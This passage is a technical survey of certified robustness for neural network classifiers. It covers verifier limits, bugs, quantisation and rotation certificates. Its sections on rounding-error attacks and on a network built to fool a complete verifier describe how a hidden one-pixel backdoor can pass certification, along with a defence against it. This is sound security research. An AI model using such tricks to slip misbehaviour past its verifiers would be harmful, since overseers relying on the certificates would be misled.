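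The two distillation papers show how much the training setup matters. De Palma reports 64.60% certified accuracy for CC-Dist at 2/255. Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and got 59.80%, against 65.20% for AD-CERT in the same test. They acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap. The retuning study treats differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because repeated training runs vary by about that much. By that standard, CC-Dist, SABR and MTL-IBP are tied at 2/255, and AD-CERT is barely ahead of them.

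### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Some loss may come from robustness itself, and some from the need to prove it. De Palma's students and teachers have the same design, which helps to separate the two:

| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher, PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student, CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
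| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher, PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student, CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher, PGD | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student, CC-Dist | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

At 8/255 the student is 23 points less accurate than the teacher on clean images but less than five points less accurate under attack. If the teacher's true robust accuracy is close to its accuracy under AutoAttack, a network can be this robust without its clean accuracy falling to 55%, and most of the student's loss comes from making its robustness provable. Nobody has proved the teacher's robustness, though, so its true robust accuracy could be lower. At the smaller radii the student loses much less.

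In principle, making a network certifiable with interval analysis need not reduce its accuracy. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function closely and has interval bounds that match the function's minimum and maximum to within the tolerance on every box in that set. So if a continuous function could classify images robustly with a clear margin, some network could do almost the same and be certified with IBP.

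The theorem doesn't show whether training would find such a network, and the network may be enormous. The proof builds it from small bumps on a grid, much like the two-layer version of the dip. With ten grid positions per pixel, a network for MNIST images would need 10^784 bumps. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to many other activation functions, but also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can construct these networks in general.

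Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid choice of robustness regions around them for which interval analysis cannot prove the network robust. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which lets the network depend on the regions. If the regions are fixed in advance with gaps between them, some network has the required interval bounds.

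For any radius below 1, they also constructed a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. The points are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, so the limit comes from combining intervals with a single hidden layer. This particular limit does not apply to deeper networks, including the seven-layer networks in the table.

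These theorems don't establish how accurate a certifiable network of practical size can be. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, given SortNet's lead there. SortNet's 40.39% shows that certified accuracy at that radius can exceed the roughly 36% reached by ReLU networks. But SortNet labels only 54.84% of clean images correctly, so changing the architecture has not eliminated the loss of ordinary accuracy.

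## What does a certificate leave unproved about a deployed system?

A certificate is a mathematical statement about one network, one input and one robustness region. A deployed system can still fail in cases the certificate seems to cover. The hardware may compute scores slightly different from those of the network in the proof, the verifier may have a bug, or the input may change in a way the region does not include.

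### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers just above 2^24 are two apart, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0, whereas 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Software adds the terms of a layer in different orders on different hardware, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores.

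Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to find adversarial examples in regions that a complete verifier had declared robust. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would make the proof fail.
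2. Use the verifier to find the point in the region with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels, and keep those that lower the margin on the real program.

Such tiny changes barely affect the exact scores, but they change the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing a convolution, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these.

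The darkened images lie at the edge of robustness by design, so the failure rate of 82 out of 320 doesn't apply to ordinary images. The largest margin the attack overcame was only 0.00032, so a proved margin of 0.1 would probably have been safe. CROWN's looser bounds helped here, because it proved none of the darkened images robust but still proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust.

To allow for rounding errors, an analyst might verify a network at ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that nothing proves this margin is large enough, and that a network's designer can make rounding errors matter more. They built a network in which one score is a constant 10⁻⁷ and the other is exactly zero throughout the region. CROWN declared the network robust, but rounding errors could push the second score above the first. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ would make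 their sizes look normal.

### A network built to deceive a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, considered a designer who submits a network to a certifying authority and wants to hide a backdoor, a pattern that triggers misbehaviour. Their network contains a switch neuron that computes

ReLU(ωb − ω + 1),

where ω = 10¹⁷ and b is a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the image. When b = 1, the exact answer is 1. But 64-bit numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so the 1 disappears if a program adds it before the two large terms cancel. The real network adds it last and the switch works. The solver inside the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues lost it, so the verifier treated the switch as permanently off.

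Zombori and colleagues added this switch to an MNIST classifier trained with the certified method of Wong and Kolter. If the top-left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can always make the pixel that bright, so the true robust accuracy is zero. The verifier reported it as 95.62%, the same as without the backdoor.

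A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, but the deception still almost always worked in a smaller test network when the weight was spread over 50 layers, with typical weights between 2 and 3.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two large weights no longer cancelled. Depending on which of the two is larger, the switch either stays off permanently or becomes detectable by the verifier. In one test where the backdoor survived, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. An authority could also certify only the altered copy. This defence is specific to the attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible. Ordinary training rarely produces weights that cancel so precisely, so the danger is greatest when the supplier has a reason to cheat.

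### Allowing for rounding in the proof

DeepZ and DeepPoly round their bounds outward, so rounding in their own calculations cannot push the true value outside the bounds. But the proof may still not hold for the deployed program if it assumes exact arithmetic and the program rounds. Suppose, for example, that class A leads by 2c − 1, where c = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact lead is 1 for every input, and a verifier with 64-bit intervals can prove it. A 32-bit program that adds from left to right gets c = 0, so A loses by 1 for every input. A designer could use such rounding differences to make a network behave well on the test machine and badly on the customer's.

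A verifier can also include the network's own rounding errors in its bounds, but those errors depend on how the program computes each layer. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd convolution or to less precise 16-bit numbers would invalidate such a proof or require a new analysis. They recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

Even the validity of a counterexample can depend on the software. Earlier verification competitions allowed counterexamples slightly outside the region, so one verifier could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Under the stricter 2026 rule that Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns points,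 but does not count against a verifier that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts under this rule are reproducible but still depend on the implementation.

Integer arithmetic avoids much of the problem, because integer sums are the same in any order as long as they fit in the available bits. Quantised networks store weights and intermediate values as small integers, mainly to save memory and time. But quantising a network changes its scores, so a certificate for the original network may not hold for the quantised one. It still holds if the changes are small enough. For example, if the original margin is at least 0.5 and no score changes by more than 0.1, the quantised network's margin is at least 0.3.

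Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use zonotopes to bound this change. They pass one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then bound the difference between the outputs. The quantised network rounds each hidden value to a whole number and limits it to a range from 0 to some maximum. Debbas and colleagues enclose both operations in one step. If a value h ranges from −2 to 3.2 and the maximum is 15, their rule gives

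(2/3)h + 0.5, plus or minus 0.83.

Enclosing the rounding first and the limit second would give a total error of about 1.04 and add two error terms instead of one.

On the small ACAS Xu networks, analysis with plain zonotopes was on average nearly 300 times faster than a polyhedral analysis in QEBVerif, an earlier tool. Zonotopes with extra linear constraints gave error bounds 70% to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's at the two smallest radii, but QEBVerif was more precise at larger radii. These networks have only five inputs, so the results are weak evidence about image classifiers.

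### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier's code can be unsound even if its method is sound. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of transformer image classifiers. No other verifier found a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs turned out to be unsound because of a problem involving an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built questions with known answers by planting 206 adversarial examples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs each. They trained each network for two conflicting aims, to misclassify the planted points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They required only a small error at each planted point, because larger errors were easier for attacks to find. They also trained on each image's perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data, since correcting one perturbation could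 undo progress on earlier ones.

Zhou and colleagues kept only the regions where two very thorough attacks, PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and AutoAttack, missed the planted adversarial example. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted examples were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

The benchmark exposed false proofs in three well-known verifiers:

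| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | Two with average pooling | A wrong assumption in a shared library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh and two transformers | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None found, transformers not supported | – |
| PyRAT | None found, transformers not supported | – |

Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library assumed that the windows were always side by side, so its bounds were wrong when they overlapped or left gaps. On one network with nine planted examples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly reported all nine regions as robust when they split on neurons. Comparing their results would not have revealed the error, because both used the same code. The developers have since fixed it. No verifier gave a false proof on the plain fully connected or convolutional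 ReLU networks, so the errors found were in less common types of layer.

Passing SoundnessBench does not prove that a verifier is sound, just as a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. The test also depends on developers not knowing the answers. Zhou and colleagues included other questions without planted counterexamples, but Kaulen and colleagues state openly that every property in the 2025 competition's version is false. A verifier could pass that version by never claiming a proof.

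Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check. Suppose in one case of the search, an adversarial example would have to satisfy x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two conditions gives x + y ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the first. Finding the right combination of conditions may take a long search, but a short program can check it with exact fractions. The program must also check that the cases together cover the whole region. Users then have to trust only the checker, not the verifier's search or its rounding. The proof still doesn't account for any difference between the network it describes and the one in use. Zhou and colleagues also note that each proof-checking system works with only one verifier, so it cannot test the others.

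### What the region leaves out

Even with perfect software, each certificate covers only one image and the small region around it. A certified accuracy of 64% on 10,000 test images estimates, to within about one percentage point, the share of similar images that a verifier could certify. It does not show which new images are safe, and the estimate may be wrong if they come from a different source. An operator could run a verifier on every image the system receives. Computing bounds in a single pass may be fast enough, but a full branch-and-bound search can take many minutes.

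The operator also has no correct label for a new image, so a valid certificate may protect a wrong answer.

The shape of the region matters as well. At ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ certificate for an MNIST image allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8. But it does not cover a change of 0.11 to a single pixel. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a general rule for such mismatches. The ℓp distance is the p-th root of the sum of the changes' absolute values, each raised to the power p, and ℓ∞ is the limit for large p. If an image has d pixels, an ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees robustness in the ℓq distance only up to

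min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) · r.

This is why the ℓ2 certificates of randomised smoothing cover such small ℓ∞ balls on large images.

### Certifying rotations

Pixel distances can be a poor measure of the changes that matter, such as rotations. Turning an MNIST digit by 5 degrees moves a point ten pixels from the centre by 0.87 of a pixel. At the sharp edge of a stroke, this can change a pixel's brightness by about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the rotated image would also include a uniform grey image, so no useful classifier could be robust across the whole ball.

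A verifier can instead use a region that contains only rotations of the original image. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, so these images form a curve in the space of all images. The pixels of a rotated image don't line up with those of the original, so software usually computes each new brightness as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. The verifier has to bound this average over a range of angles.

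Boxes can be enough to certify rotations over a small range of angles. A turn of 0.1 degrees moves the same point by only 0.017 pixels, so an interval of radius 0.009 can enclose its brightness at a sharp edge. Fifty such boxes cover all angles from 0 to 5 degrees, so a verifier that proves the network robust on every box has proved it robust over the whole range. Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotations with this kind of interpolation, and split the region into smaller parts to keep the bounds tight.

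The number of boxes grows quickly when the image can change in several ways. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way need 600 boxes of this size. Also allowing shifts of up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, in steps of 0.02, would raise this to 24 million. Zonotopes and linear bounds can cover wider ranges because they record how the pixels change together. For example, when a stroke turns, the pixels on one side brighten as those on the other darken.

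Randomised smoothing can avoid the splitting by adding noise to the angle instead of the pixels. Its proof must account for interpolation errors, because rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by 30.

All these proofs depend on the formula for the rotated image. A photograph from a tilted camera also has different lighting, sensor noise and perhaps a different background, so it may lie off the certified curve of rotated images. Certifying a small ℓ∞ ball around each point on the curve covers some of these differences, but makes the proof harder.

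### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, and could even reduce security if users rely on it too much. Their central point is that an attacked image can also be certified. A deployed system receives an image with no indication of whether someone has altered it. If an attacker has already pushed the image into the wrong class, the certificate may show only that the wrong label is stable. In an extreme case, a smoothed classifier could return the same class with probability 0.75 for every image. Such a classifier would be useless, but with σ = 0.5, randomised smoothing would certify every image at a radius of 0.34.

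When there is a known limit on the attacker, a certificate can show that an attack did not change the network's label. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a missing certificate is the only reliable, actionable information that certification currently provides. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, and the altered image has a certificate of radius 0.1. The original image lies within the certified region, so the network must give it the same label. That label might be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. If the radius were only 0.05, the original could lie outside the region and have a different label.

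Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who can change the input only up to a certain limit, so much of the dispute is about whether defenders can know that limit. They usually cannot know it for a website where anyone may upload any picture, but they might for a sensor whose manufacturer guarantees a maximum measurement error.

Certificates may also help attackers. Someone who knows that an image is safe up to 0.05 can skip that region and search further out, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Secrecy may slow an attack, but the proof holds without it, so an attacker who knows the radius still cannot find an adversarial example within that radius.

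They also point out that certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that people would not notice, and that certificates do not address backdoors or model theft. Backdoors are a less clear-cut case, because a sound proof does rule out any trigger that fits inside the certified region, which is why Zombori and colleagues had to fool the verifier. A larger trigger, such as a sticker, can still fall outside the region.

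Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they expect words such as "guarantee" to make users complacent and lead them to neglect other protections. They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

The case for certification is stronger when the alternative is a heuristic defence. Several teams have shown that a new attack can reduce such a defence's measured accuracy from 50% to zero. A new attack cannot invalidate a certified accuracy unless the proof or the verifier is faulty, or the running program does not match the certified network. The guarantee lasts only while the weights, input region and arithmetic stay the same, so a retrained network must be certified again.

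A narrow proof is most useful when the inputs it covers match a real requirement. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues proved properties over whole ranges of flight situations, not just around individual points. For photographs, nobody has a comparably complete description of which changes should leave the label the same.
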